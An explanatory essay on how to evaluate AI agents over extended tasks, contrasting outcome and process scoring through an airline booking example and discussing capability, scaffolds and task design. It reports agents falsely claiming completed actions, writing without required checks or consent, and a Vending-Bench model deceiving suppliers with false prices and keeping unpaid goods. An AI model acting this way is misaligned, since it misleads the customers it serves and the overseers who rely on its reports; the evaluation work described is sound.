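# Measuring AI capabilities exercised over extended processes

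## Outputs, trajectories and the parts of an agent test

A language model is a program that continues text. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act in steps toward a goal, such as by searching a website, running a command or writing to a customer. Agents now fix software, handle service requests and carry out research, often over hundreds of steps. Much of what an agent can or cannot do shows in the steps it takes as well as in its final output. Evaluation, the practice of testing what an AI system can do, developed around systems that gave one answer and stopped.

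MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for years a standard test of professional knowledge, works in this older way. The evaluator gives the model multiple-choice questions and compares its answers with a key. The score is the share of right answers. The model doesn't have to write anything. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes a common shortcut in which the testing software reads the probability that the model assigns to each of the letters A to D. Each question is independent of the others, so a model that misses question 12 gets the same question 13 as a model that got it right.

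That independence is lost once the system acts on something that keeps its state. If an airline's service agent charges the wrong card at step 12, it starts step 13 with a customer who has been wrongly charged. Mistakes can spread and compound, as engineers at the AI company Anthropic point out in their guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), describes agents that iterate over thousands of actions, which gives mistakes many steps over which to spread. The same agent may also take a different route the next time it starts from the same point. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) list this in *Beyond Component Testing* as one of five mismatches between agents and classical software testing.

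### An airline agent and its parts

Suppose an airline has an agent that handles changes to bookings. A customer holds an economy ticket for a morning flight on 20 May and wants the evening flight instead. The agent works under a written policy, here the one that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote for their test of simulated customer service. Three of its rules matter for this request:

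- Before any change to the booking database, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes.
- It may not move a basic economy ticket to another flight.
- If the flights change, the customer must name a gift card or credit card for the payment or refund.

The booking software does not enforce the rule on basic economy and will move such a ticket if the agent tries, so the agent has to check for itself.

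The *model* in this example only produces text. The *scaffold* is the surrounding software that passes the policy and the conversation to the model, detects when the model's text contains a call to a tool such as the flight search, executes the call, and feeds the result back for the next step. Wolfe's *Agent Evaluation* gives a small example of this loop. The agent is asked whom a character in *The Simpsons* is named after. It searches for the character, looks up the words "named after" on the page it finds, and answers "Richard Nixon".

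An *agent* is a model plus its scaffold. *Messier* (2026), a corpus of agent test results, uses the same definition. A score therefore reflects the model and scaffold together. In the published findings that Kirgis and colleagues collected, adding a missing tool to the scaffold frequently raised performance by more than 10%, with no change to the model.

The *environment* is everything the agent acts on during the test, which here means the booking database, the flight search and the customer. A second language model usually plays the customer. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, and its *trajectory* is the full sequence of states, actions and observations.

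The *outcome* is the state of the environment, or the work handed in, when the run ends, as distinct from the agent's own account of events. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The two differ often enough to matter. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, 650 executions across 16 systems passed the check on the agent's reply but failed the strict evaluation, which also covered what the agent had done.

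The *log* is the stored record of a trajectory, and it may be incomplete. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a typical raw log as having one entry per event, including the start and end of the run and each model response, tool call and status message. Kirgis and colleagues would add the agent's initial instructions and tools, and the grader's input and decision. A small detail of the scaffold can determine what the log omits. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) built a checker that stops an airline agent's forbidden database call before it takes effect and removes the agent's turn from the record. An earlier checker, ToolGuard, leaves the blocked call in place with a "policy violation" notice. If two agents tried the same forbidden change, one under each checker, only the ToolGuard log would show the attempt.

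(Usage varies across the literature. Anthropic uses "trajectory" for the record itself, other writers call a run a trial, a rollout or an episode, and "harness" can mean either the scaffold or the separate software that hosts the test and does the grading.)

### States, actions and two kinds of score

Write s0 for the state of the environment at the start, a1 for the agent's first action, s1 for the state after it, and so on up to the last action aT and the final state sT. The trajectory is then

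s0, a1, s1, a2, s2, ..., aT, sT

Each action also returns an observation to the agent, such as a search result or the customer's reply, which this shorthand leaves out.

A faultless run of the booking change might take six actions. The agent asks for the customer's ID and booking number (a1). It reads the reservation and sees that the ticket is ordinary economy (a2). It searches the evening flights (a3), then tells the customer about the new flight and the $64 extra fare and asks for a payment card and approval (a4). It calls the tool that changes the booking (a5) and confirms the change to the customer (a6). The database changes only once, at a5, so s0 to s4 are identical and so are s5 and s6.

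Outcome scoring grades a run by its last state and nothing else. Process scoring may use the whole sequence:

outcome score = f(sT)

process score = g(s0, a1, s1, ..., aT, sT)

Any outcome score is also a process score that ignores everything before sT, but the reverse is not true. The distinction also depends on what counts as the state, which here is only the database. If the state included the conversation, sT would contain a transcript of nearly the whole run, and there would be almost no difference between the two kinds of score.

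Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, proves a general version of this limit on graders. The proof applies to any property of a run, such as whether the customer agreed before the agent charged the card, and to any checker that has only a partial view of the run. The checker can be right about every run if and only if no two runs look the same in that view but differ in the property. If two such runs exist, the checker gives both the same verdict and is wrong about at least one. The result covers logs as well as final states, so better grading cannot recover an event that the log omits.

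### Four runs of the same request

Suppose the agent attempts the booking change four times.

The clean run is the one above. In the run with the reversed charge, the agent skips the question, changes the booking as soon as it has found the evening flight, and charges $64 to the card on file. The customer objects. The agent moves the booking back, refunds the money, lists the details, gets a yes and makes the change again. In the lucky run, the agent never opens the reservation. It gets the yes and changes the flight, which happens to be allowed because the ticket happens to be ordinary economy. In the run with the missing write, the agent does everything properly up to the customer's yes and then announces that the change is complete without ever calling the tool. (A write is any action that changes the database.)

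| Run | Read the booking before any change | Had a yes before every write | Final database correct | Outcome score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Reversed charge | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| Lucky | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| Missing write | yes | yes (it made none) | no | 0 |

Outcome scoring reports a success rate of 75%. It usefully catches the missing write, which the customer will discover at the airport but which doesn't show in the conversation. It doesn't distinguish the clean run from the two that broke or skipped a rule. It also doesn't distinguish between failures. When the write is missing, sT equals s0, so an agent that did sound work until its last step gets the same zero as one that never replied.

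A process score can keep all of this, but someone still has to decide how much each difference should count. Counting the "yes" entries in the first three columns gives 3, 2, 2 and 2, so a run that leaves the passenger without a seat on the evening flight gets the same score as one where the agent skipped a lookup.

Outcome scoring misses the reversed charge only because this airline's database stores the current booking and balances but no payment history. If it kept one, as the order records in τ-bench's retail half do, the charge and the refund would both remain in sT, and a strict comparison would fail the run. What outcome scoring can detect therefore depends partly on what the environment's designers chose to store.

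The literature calls the lucky run a *near miss*, meaning that a passing run includes a write made without a check the policy requires first. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that in passing runs, 25.4% of an ordinary agent's successful writes lacked at least one required lookup in airline tasks, and 47.6% in retail. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, cites a lower airline figure from Rabinovich and colleagues, 8 to 17% of state-changing calls. These rates depend on the agent and on which lookups the checker requires, so a stricter list will produce more near misses. Still, near misses are unlikely to be rare, because the final database may not show whether the agent followed the required procedure. Kang and colleagues count about two thirds of the airline policy's requirements as procedural, such as consent, lookups and the order of steps.

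Huang's own data come from a telephone company's simulated support desk. The outcome check failed 231 of the 456 runs. Adding a checker that compared each log with the written rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391, so it flagged 160 of the 225 runs (71%) that had passed the outcome check. In one of those 160 runs, the agent read that the contract for a line had ended but restored the line anyway, and the run still passed the outcome check.

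Some flagged steps are less serious. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) examine an airline run in which the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate reservations and received the full outcome score. Their tool gave the run only 85 out of 100 because the agent had written to the customer and called a tool in the same message, made some mildly subjective remarks, and failed to re-read the database after the cancellations. The first two break the airline's rules. Re-reading the database is sensible practice, but the policy does not require it; the tool derived that requirement from its own predicted plan for the task.

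Some violations don't change the database. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) notes that the official airline score misses cases where an agent promises the customer a forbidden action but does not carry it out.

A judge that reads the whole conversation does not necessarily reach a better verdict. In Im's experiment, human annotators confirmed 11 airline and retail runs in which the agent made a write that the policy forbade. A language model judge that read the transcripts passed 10 or 11 of these runs, depending on what else it was given to read. A crude check that used no model, and only compared whether the task called for a write with whether one had occurred, caught all 11. Evaluators disagree about whether outcomes are enough to support a claim about capability, and both sides can cite evidence of this kind.

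### From answer keys to long tasks

For years, researchers relied mainly on single-answer benchmarks. They moved from GLUE and SuperGLUE, which are collections of short language-understanding tasks, to MMLU, which El Filali and Bedar say the leading models have now effectively solved.

Researchers were grading steps in mathematics before tests of agents became common. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models at DeepMind on grade-school word problems and measured two error rates separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose written reasoning contains at least one wrong step, the equivalent of an agent's lucky run. Training on final answers alone and training on worked solutions gave similar final-answer error, 23.5%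 and 22.3%. But trace error was 12.4% for the best model trained by reinforcement directly on final answers and 3.8% for the best one trained on steps. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a wrong step. Depending on whether one or both had to object, the first trace-error figure ranges from 2.1% to 22.8% and the second from 0.5% to 7.1%.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) applied the idea to harder problems, with a stronger model and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers used these labels to train a second model to estimate the probability that each step was correct. They multiplied the probabilities to score each solution, then selected the highest-scoring of many attempts at each problem. The selected solutions were correct for 78.2% of a representative set of test problems,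 clearly more than when a grader trained on final answers made the selection.

Both studies were about training and checking written reasoning, and neither involved action in an environment. A solver can cross out a bad line of algebra without harm, but an agent that has wrongly charged a card can correct the mistake only by making a second transaction.

The interactive benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 added environments to agent tests. In WebArena, agents work in a browser, and for tasks that change data the graders check the site's own records, so an order counts only if it appears there. OSWorld extended this to a whole operating system, with scripts that inspect files, settings and databases afterwards. SWE-bench took real bug reports from public software projects and graded each fix by running the project's tests. On its Verified subset, scores rose from 40% to over 80% in a single year,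 according to Anthropic. Tasks then grew longer, but grading has changed less. Terminal-Bench includes jobs that can take hours, such as building a Linux kernel from source and training a machine-learning model. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of command-line agents, concludes that evaluations still emphasise final outcomes and reveal the quality of the process only unevenly.

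## Stating what capability is being measured

The airline agent left the right booking in the database in three runs out of four. That is its performance, meaning what it did in those runs. An airline deciding whether to let customers use the agent needs to know its capability, meaning what it can do under stated conditions, including on requests nobody has tried yet. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test items. One failure doesn't show that a capability is missing, because it may come from an unlucky sample, an ambiguous instruction or an error in the grading software.

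Capability also differs from propensity, which is what a system tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, separate the two by their effect on success. More capability never hurts. They start from a standard model in educational testing, where a system with capability θ attempts a task of difficulty b:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

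The number a sets how steeply the probability rises. A system whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and with a = 1 a system two units above it succeeds 88% of the time. A propensity can be too weak or too strong for a task, so it has a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u, and the model multiplies two such curves:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 midway between the limits. The airline agent's readiness to ask for confirmation would follow this curve, because an agent that asks too rarely charges cards without consent, and one that asks too often queries every detail until the customer gives up. In the tests by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

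An agent that can check a fare class but seldom does may score as low as one that can't. A definition of capability therefore has to account for cases where the system wasn't really attempting the task.

### The conditional analysis

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts an old idea from the philosophy of action that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. It begins with a naive test, in which a model counts as having an ability if it answers a single question correctly. A program that picks words at random would occasionally pass this test, and a capable model might fail because of a badly chosen prompt. A model told to reply "57" to everything would also answer "What is 23 + 34?" correctly without doing any addition.

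Their definition deals with all of these. A model M is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across test questions: if M's output is best explained by its being directed at X, then M succeeds at X. Background conditions include the prompt and the surrounding software. They use "trying" as shorthand for the "if" clause, without assuming that the model has intentions.

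Under one proposed behavioural test, a model is trying to do X if its output changes when the tester alters something that matters to X and stays the same when the tester alters something that doesn't. If a model answers "57" to an addition question and still answers "57" when 24 replaces 23, it wasn't adding. An evaluator then runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail this test, and measures how often the rest succeed. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to establish the ability.

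(The authors don't regard the test as final. Two different computations can pass it equally well, and in some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters. They expect that some cases will require looking inside the model.)

The definition explains why a model trained to refuse requests for hate speech can usually still produce it. The training makes the model try less often but has little effect on whether it succeeds when it tries. If the training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, most people would say it had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this as a version of a well-known counterexample. They borrow a fix, which requires that the model have some action practically available to it that would bring about X if tried. They suggest measuring availability by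 how likely the model is to produce the relevant text.

### Long tasks

The test for trying works well on the lucky run, in which the airline agent changed the flight without opening the reservation. The policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy tickets, but the agent never checked the ticket type, so it would have changed a basic economy flight too. Its actions were therefore directed at changing the flight rather than at changing it only if the policy allowed.

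The discarding step is harder for long runs, because an agent can pursue its goal for thirty steps and then drift, settle for something easier or stop. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks and read many of the trajectories. They found that GPT-5.4 tended to give up on difficult tasks, and did so more under a generic scaffold, Terminus-2, than under its developer's own, Codex. Whether a model keeps trying therefore depends partly on the software around it.

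Suppose an agent makes 100 runs at a forty-step task. It pursues the goal to the end in 70 runs and succeeds in 63 of those. In the other 30, it stops pursuing the goal midway and fails. The success rate is 90% if we discard the 30 lapses and 63% if we include them. The higher figure is some evidence of how the model might perform in a scaffold that reminded it of the goal. It is probably too high even for that, because agents are more likely to lapse on harder runs, so discarding the lapses leaves an easier sample. Harding and Sharadin themselves advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. For a claim about extended work, 63% is the better default, because staying directed at the goal for forty steps is a large part of what the airline is paying for.

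Unlike a random typist's success, a model's single success on a long task is unlikely to be pure chance. It may still depend on smaller pieces of luck, such as correctly guessing a fare class, so the definition needs the word "reliably". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) quantifies this by counting a task as within a model's capability only if the model's probability of success exceeds a chosen threshold.

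An average pass rate alone doesn't show how many tasks a model can do or how reliably it does them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an invented case in which a model attempts ten tasks four times each and solves six of them every time and the other four never, for a pass rate of 60%. A model that solved nine of the tasks on two or three of the four attempts could also score 60% (24 of 40 attempts), though it can do more of the tasks and does none of them reliably.

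### Results, control or process

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about where an extended capability lies.

On the *results view*, a capability is the ability to reliably bring about certain end states, by whatever route. Customers who ask a system to make a booking mostly care about getting the booking, and an evaluator who prescribes the route may penalise a better one that nobody had thought of. Evaluators can also use the same standard for people and machines. The weakness of this view is that a test covers only some situations, and a good record on those may depend on luck or shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

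The *control view* defines the capability as keeping the work under control, which includes noticing errors, recovering from them and stopping at the right time. *HINTBench* (2026) gives an example in which an agent asks a document editor to change a title, gets a permission error, and tells the user that the title has been changed. The lack of permission may be nobody's fault, but the agent received the error message and still misreported what happened.

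Evaluators can measure how well an agent recovers from errors by interfering with a run. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, measures success at a step when the model continues from its own earlier steps, from correct answers supplied to it, and from false ones. An agent that scored 60% from its own steps, 90% from correct answers and 30% from false ones would be good at the step itself but poor at recovering from earlier errors. A tester could plant a wrong fare class in the airline agent's notes and see whether the agent rereads the reservation.

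A test of recovery needs planted faults, because an agent that makes no errors has nothing to recover from. Such a test can also be scored by outcome, by checking whether the booking ends up right despite the false note. To that extent, the control view mostly adds to the results view by specifying the conditions under which an agent should still get the right result.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) go further in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*. They argue for a *process view*, in which intelligence consists in the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and the finished product is only a trace of that activity. For example, a published proof omits the abandoned approaches, so someone who has only read finished proofs has not learned to prove theorems. Generative models learn mostly from such traces, so they may be able to reproduce the products of a capacity without having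 it.

Richardson and colleagues distinguish three degrees of similarity between two systems. Weak equivalence means the systems produce the same outputs for the same inputs. Hard equivalence means they run the same algorithm on the same basic operations. Zenon Pylyshyn set this standard for models of human cognition in the 1980s, but Richardson and colleagues consider it neither attainable nor desirable for AI. Strong equivalence, as they redefine it, lies between these two and means a match on seven features of the process. They coded nine kinds of agentic system, from early prompting methods to coding agents and automated researchers, on whether the system carries out each feature, only displays it (the output looks as if the feature were present when it isn't), or does neither.

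| Feature | What the solver does | Coding of the nine kinds of system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generative trial and revision | Makes many attempts and refines them through failure | All carry it out, reasoning models only on hard tasks |
| Temporal extension | Returns to the material on separate occasions and reworks earlier attempts | All only display it |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Tolerates not knowing and resists a premature answer | All only display it |
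| Feedback with the medium | Lets the material change the course of the work | Seven carry it out, two do neither |
| Value-laden framing | Judges which problems and moves are worthwhile | One displays it, eight do neither |
| Social and dialogical accountability | Answers to other people's challenges | Four display it, five do neither |
| Formative dimension | Is changed by the practice | Three display it, six do neither |

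None of the nine carries out more than two of the seven features. To measure them, Richardson and colleagues propose a *process audit*, in which people and machines do the same tasks and raters score the whole trajectory with a rubric. Reading the agent's reasoning isn't enough, since it may not reflect what produced the answer, so they add four probes that intervene in the work. All four can be adapted to the airline:

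- In the ill-posed problem probe, the solver gets a question with too little information for a single answer. The customer might ask for "the evening flight" when there are two.
- The mid-task perturbation probe introduces new information partway through. The last seat might sell out just after the customer has said yes.
- In the dialogical challenge probe, someone disputes the solver's current answer. The customer might insist that basic economy tickets can be moved, and the rater looks at whether the agent deals with the objection or simply gives in.
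- The sustained-return task brings the solver back to a related problem in a later session, after the tester has removed its stored record of the earlier one. The rater looks for anything it has carried forward.

### Does the process view hold up?

A model can match people's outputs through a different process. Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, seems to be an example. It predicts people's choices better than models built for that purpose. But it often still fits those choices when testers remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it doesn't use what the instructions mean.

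Yet the testers found the difference by changing the inputs and looking at the outputs. Centaur matches people on the original experiments but not on altered ones, so a wide enough test of weak equivalence would have caught it. Checking outcomes is also enough for most of the probes, provided that, for example, the airline tasks are built so that only an agent that notices the ambiguity or the sold-out seat can end with the right database. The exception is the sustained-return task. Without its notes, a deployed agent can't carry anything forward, because its model's weights are fixed between releases, so the task's design guarantees that it fails.

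The choice of seven features is also open to question. Richardson and colleagues draw them from work in philosophy, cognitive science and the arts. Their paper is theoretical and presents no new data, so it offers no evidence that the list is complete or that an agent with more of the features does better on unfamiliar tasks. For machines, they predict that a system designed to carry out a feature will score higher on the audit of that feature. Confirming this would validate the audit but would not show that the feature matters for the work.

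They cite a school experiment showing that process matters for people who are learning. Students with unrestricted use of an AI tool solved more practice problems, but then scored 17% lower without it than students who had never had it. But the students needed the practice to build a skill, and an agent with fixed weights does not build skills through practice.

Richardson and colleagues anticipate the objection that the features impose a human pattern on machines, and find the same cycle of trial and revision in honeybee swarms and slime moulds. But they apply the standard for temporal extension unevenly. Their biological examples are trails and foraging histories that build up over time, even though a trail lies outside any single ant. They don't count an agent that reads back its own notes, because they require the solver itself to carry the earlier work. If the trail counts because it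 belongs to the colony, then the notes should count when "agent" means a model together with its scaffold and memory.

Some features also suit research better than service work. For example, a scientist may be doing her job well when she decides that her assigned question is the wrong one, but an airline agent that sets aside the refund policy because it disagrees with it is doing its job badly.

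The view has the most difficulty with a system that gets better results from a less extensive process. Richardson and colleagues accept that a solver with a worse answer and a more extensive process could score higher on their audit. Shi and colleagues' data suggest that such cases could arise in practice. On the easiest tasks, three frontier models used 42% as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) as five weaker ones. The weaker models' extra turns came mostly from misread instructions and repeated tool calls. Richardson and colleagues don't have this kind of process in mind, but a rater counting revisions might easily give credit for it.

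If the agent with the thinner process succeeds more often, even when testers plant faults and change the details, it is better at the job. Richardson and colleagues could agree, because their claim is about intelligence, but in that case the audit measures something the airline didn't ask about. A statement of capability should include steps when someone is owed them, as the customer is owed the question before being charged, or when the agent's success without them would depend on luck. A feature such as repeated revision could also be included if it predicted success in untested conditions, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

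### Whose capability is it?

An agent's score depends on both its model and its scaffold, but how much the scaffold contributes is disputed. Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, argues that once models are capable enough, many further gains on long tasks depend on the system around them. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results on a small set of software repairs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% under one scaffold and 34% under another, and GPT-5 Medium solved 46% and 12%.

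However, some apparent scaffold effects are noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on τ-bench's retail tasks by 0.267, or four tasks out of 15, while single-trial noise was about two tasks. Liu and Han made a more careful comparison in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), running seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds and repeating the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold.

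Particular pairings of scaffold and model did matter. The scaffold OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with the model Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it doesn't continue a response that has hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led one of them by 14 points. Liu and Han also suspect that some of the larger published gaps reflect how well someone connected each scaffold to the test. In one study they cite, a scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. So mature scaffolds may be roughly interchangeable on average, but an evaluator can't assume that for a particular pairing. The claim should also state the step budget, because an agent that needs 60 steps can't do the task within 40.

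Researchers can still describe the model alone, either by its average score across scaffolds or by its best performance. *MedicalHarness* (2026) takes the average, splitting each score into an overall mean, a model effect, a scaffold effect, an interaction between the two, and variation between reruns. The model effect is the model's mean across scaffolds minus the overall mean. Shi and colleagues fitted a related statistical model to their 54 benchmarks and found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of scaffold effects. Using the model's best performance follows from Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires only that the model succeed reliably under some set of conditions.

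Ranking models by their average score across scaffolds can give a different order from ranking them by their best score. If model A scores 80%, 78% and 40% in three scaffolds and model B scores 70% in each, B has the higher average (70% against 66%) and A has the higher best score (80% against 70%). The average depends on which scaffolds the evaluator included, and searching longer for a good scaffold can raise the best score but never lower it.

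That search for the best performance a system is capable of is called *elicitation*. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct adjustment of the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. The boundary is blurred in practice. Harding and Sharadin treat a retrained model as a new model, but they accept that if a little retraining produces an ability, the original probably had it already.

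The appropriate amount of elicitation depends on the claim. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that includes retraining, better prompts, extra tools and teams of agents in its tests for dangerous capabilities, and matches the effort to the resources a malicious user could have. But an airline that will run one fixed agent has no use for a score that only a different agent could reach.

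### A specification for the airline agent

According to Mirto and colleagues, one reason ordinary software testing fits agents badly is that goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context. They recommend writing down the limits within which the agent may act on its own. Such a specification for booking changes might read as follows.

| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Ability | Move a booking to another flight at the customer's request if the policy permits it, and otherwise decline and leave the booking as it was |
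| Conditions | A named model version and scaffold, the airline's own tools, a limit of 40 steps and a fixed token budget, and simulated customers who may be vague, mistaken or insistent |
| Allowed help | The written policy and the customer's answers, with no hints from staff and no worked examples drawn from the test requests |
| Required reliability | Success in at least 95% of runs for each type of request: permitted changes, forbidden changes, and permitted changes during which a tool fails once |
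| Forbidden paths | Changing the booking before reading the fare class or before an explicit yes, charging a card the customer didn't name, and reporting success after a failed call |
| Evidence against | A success rate clearly below 95% on any type of request, or the same action when the tester turns an ordinary ticket into basic economy |

A run succeeds only if it ends in the right state and takes no forbidden path. Of the four runs described earlier, only the clean one passes. The run with the reversed charge and the lucky run now fail along with the run with the missing write, so the agent's success rate falls from 75% to 25%. The rule about worked examples is needed because the examples an agent loads can overlap with the test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that this is true of some examples loaded by the version of τ-bench's official airline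 agent that uses them.

"Clearly below" also needs a number. *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (2021) sets out a logic of ability in which a single failed attempt counts as disconfirming evidence. That is too strict for an agent that only needs to succeed 95% of the time. If its true success rate is 95% and its runs are independent, it will succeed in 93 or fewer runs out of 100 nearly a quarter of the time, so a score of 93 is weak evidence against the claim. It will score 88 or lower less than once in 200 such tests, so a score that low would be strong evidence. A run counts as a failure if the agent loses track or gives up, but is excluded if the test itself breaks, for instance because the simulated customer departs from its script.

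Every failure also counts equally against the 95%. An airline might accept one customer in twenty having to phone instead, but it would hardly accept one in twenty finding an unauthorised charge, so it would set a separate, much lower limit for such charges. If the agent fails the test, the result applies only to this model in this scaffold. The same model might well pass in a scaffold that automatically reads the reservation before every change.

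## Setting up tasks, environments and budgets

The airline's specification states an ability, the conditions and the reliability required. To test whether an agent meets it, an evaluator has to build the tasks and the environment, and decide how much text and time the agent may use. A booking change takes only about six actions. To study longer work, the evaluator needs tasks that are long in the relevant sense, which a high step count doesn't guarantee.

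### Extended or merely large

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a task should be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that people can't trivially split into independent pieces. By this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words for a few facts isn't a long task either, since many people could each search a part. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

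A thousand separate booking changes would likewise be a large task but not an extended one. An agent with a 95% chance of handling each change correctly gets about 950 right, and a mistake with one customer doesn't affect the next. But suppose the airline cancels a flight and asks the agent to move all 150 passengers to three later flights, which have 160 free seats between them. Each seat it assigns is one fewer for the remaining passengers. Families need to travel together and some passengers have connections to catch, so at passenger 140 the agent may have to undo a choice it made at passenger 20. This task is extended, even though each step is still a booking change.

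The word "trivially" leaves room for judgement. A planner could work out the whole seating plan first, then hand the 150 changes to 150 assistants, in which case only the planning is extended. An evaluator can check a borderline task by giving its pieces to separate agents that can't see each other's work. If the combined result is as good as a single agent's, the task is large rather than extended.

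Counting actions is a poor substitute for this check, because the count depends on who does the work. METR notes that agents usually take fewer actions than people, and often write in one go code that a person would write in stages. (METR expresses the length of a task in human time instead.)

### Dependence, state, feedback and change

To find out whether the distance between two dependent steps matters, an evaluator has to vary only that distance. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond End-to-End Success* with agents in simulated computer-security environments. In their main task, Controlled State Reuse, the agent finds a value early on, carries out a fixed sequence of 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then needs the value again to get the final result. The rest of the task is the same at each length.

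Another of their tasks shows how easily such a comparison can mislead. The long version required the agent to discover an extra route as well as remember a secret. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, succeeded in four of five short runs and two of five long ones, a drop that could be mistaken for forgetting. It found the secret in all five long runs but found the route in only two, and in both of those it then used the secret correctly.

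The environment also has to preserve the consequences of the agent's actions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) does this by simulating a vending-machine business. Goods arrive days after the agent orders them, and an empty machine earns nothing. Each action advances the clock by five minutes to five hours.

Evaluators also choose what the agent remembers. In most of these runs, the model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and had to store anything older in notes and look it up again. Such a test partly measures note-taking. Still, Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when runs failed and when the 30,000 tokens filled up, so forgetting was probably not the main cause of failure.

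Agents may handle clear and ambiguous feedback differently. Shao and colleagues tried to compare the two by blocking the agent's preferred strategy with either a definite error or an unclear one, while leaving the same six-action fallback open. All 30 runs succeeded, so the task was too easy to show any difference. In a related task, they wanted to see how agents treat an ambiguous result that might or might not clear up on a retry. The agents generally switched strategy after the first ambiguous result and none of the 20 runs reached a second, so the intended comparison never took place.

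Changes introduced partway through a task test whether an agent revises its plan. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the vending test, trusted suppliers can go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The designer has to decide what triggers such a change. If a flight sells out after thirty minutes, a slow agent may not have tried to book it yet and loses little. If it sells out after the agent has placed 100 passengers, every agent that gets that far faces the same disruption, but the weakest agents never face it.

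Success conditions need to be clear to the agent as well as to the grader. The original Vending-Bench scored net worth (cash plus unsold stock at wholesale prices). In the most successful run, the agent finished with no more cash than the $500 it started with, and the rest of its net worth was stock. Version 2 scores only the bank balance after a year, a measure by which the same run would have made no profit, and the agent is told that it will be scored this way.

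A clear condition may still leave out things the evaluator cares about. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol earned an average of $14,428, but it quoted suppliers false prices and kept goods it never paid for, both of which can raise the balance. An evaluator who wants to measure honest trading has to list such conduct as a forbidden path, as the airline did with unauthorised charges.

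### Does the run reach the capability?

A long task can go wrong well before it reaches the part meant to test the agent. Shao and colleagues use *exposure* for the earliest point at which an agent has what it needs to exercise the capability being tested. In Controlled State Reuse, this is when the agent sees the exact value it will need later. An agent that never sees the value can't show whether it would have remembered it.

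Since nobody can finish the task without the value, the success rate splits into two factors:

P(success) = P(exposure) × P(success given exposure)

Shao and colleagues first ran two models 15 times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded every time and Gemini 2.5 Flash only five times. In nine of its ten failures, Flash never saw the value it needed to reuse. It saw the value in the other six runs and succeeded in five of them, so its overall success rate (6/15 × 5/6 = 5/15) understates how well it reused information. The researchers counted the value as seen only if it appeared in something the agent received, such as the output of a command, so trying to read the right file didn't count on its own.

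The logs showed that in runs that never found the value, Flash kept trying to log in to a machine over SSH, a protocol for remote access, when it should have been exploring the web services. To test whether this caused the failures, Shao and colleagues ran each of 92 generated instances of the eight-action version three times: once with no extra message, once with a useful message explaining which services used which protocol, and once with an irrelevant placebo message of the same length. The messages arrived after the agent's second command, and the useful one didn't reveal the value or where to find it.

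They then repeated the whole experiment, unchanged, on a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash.

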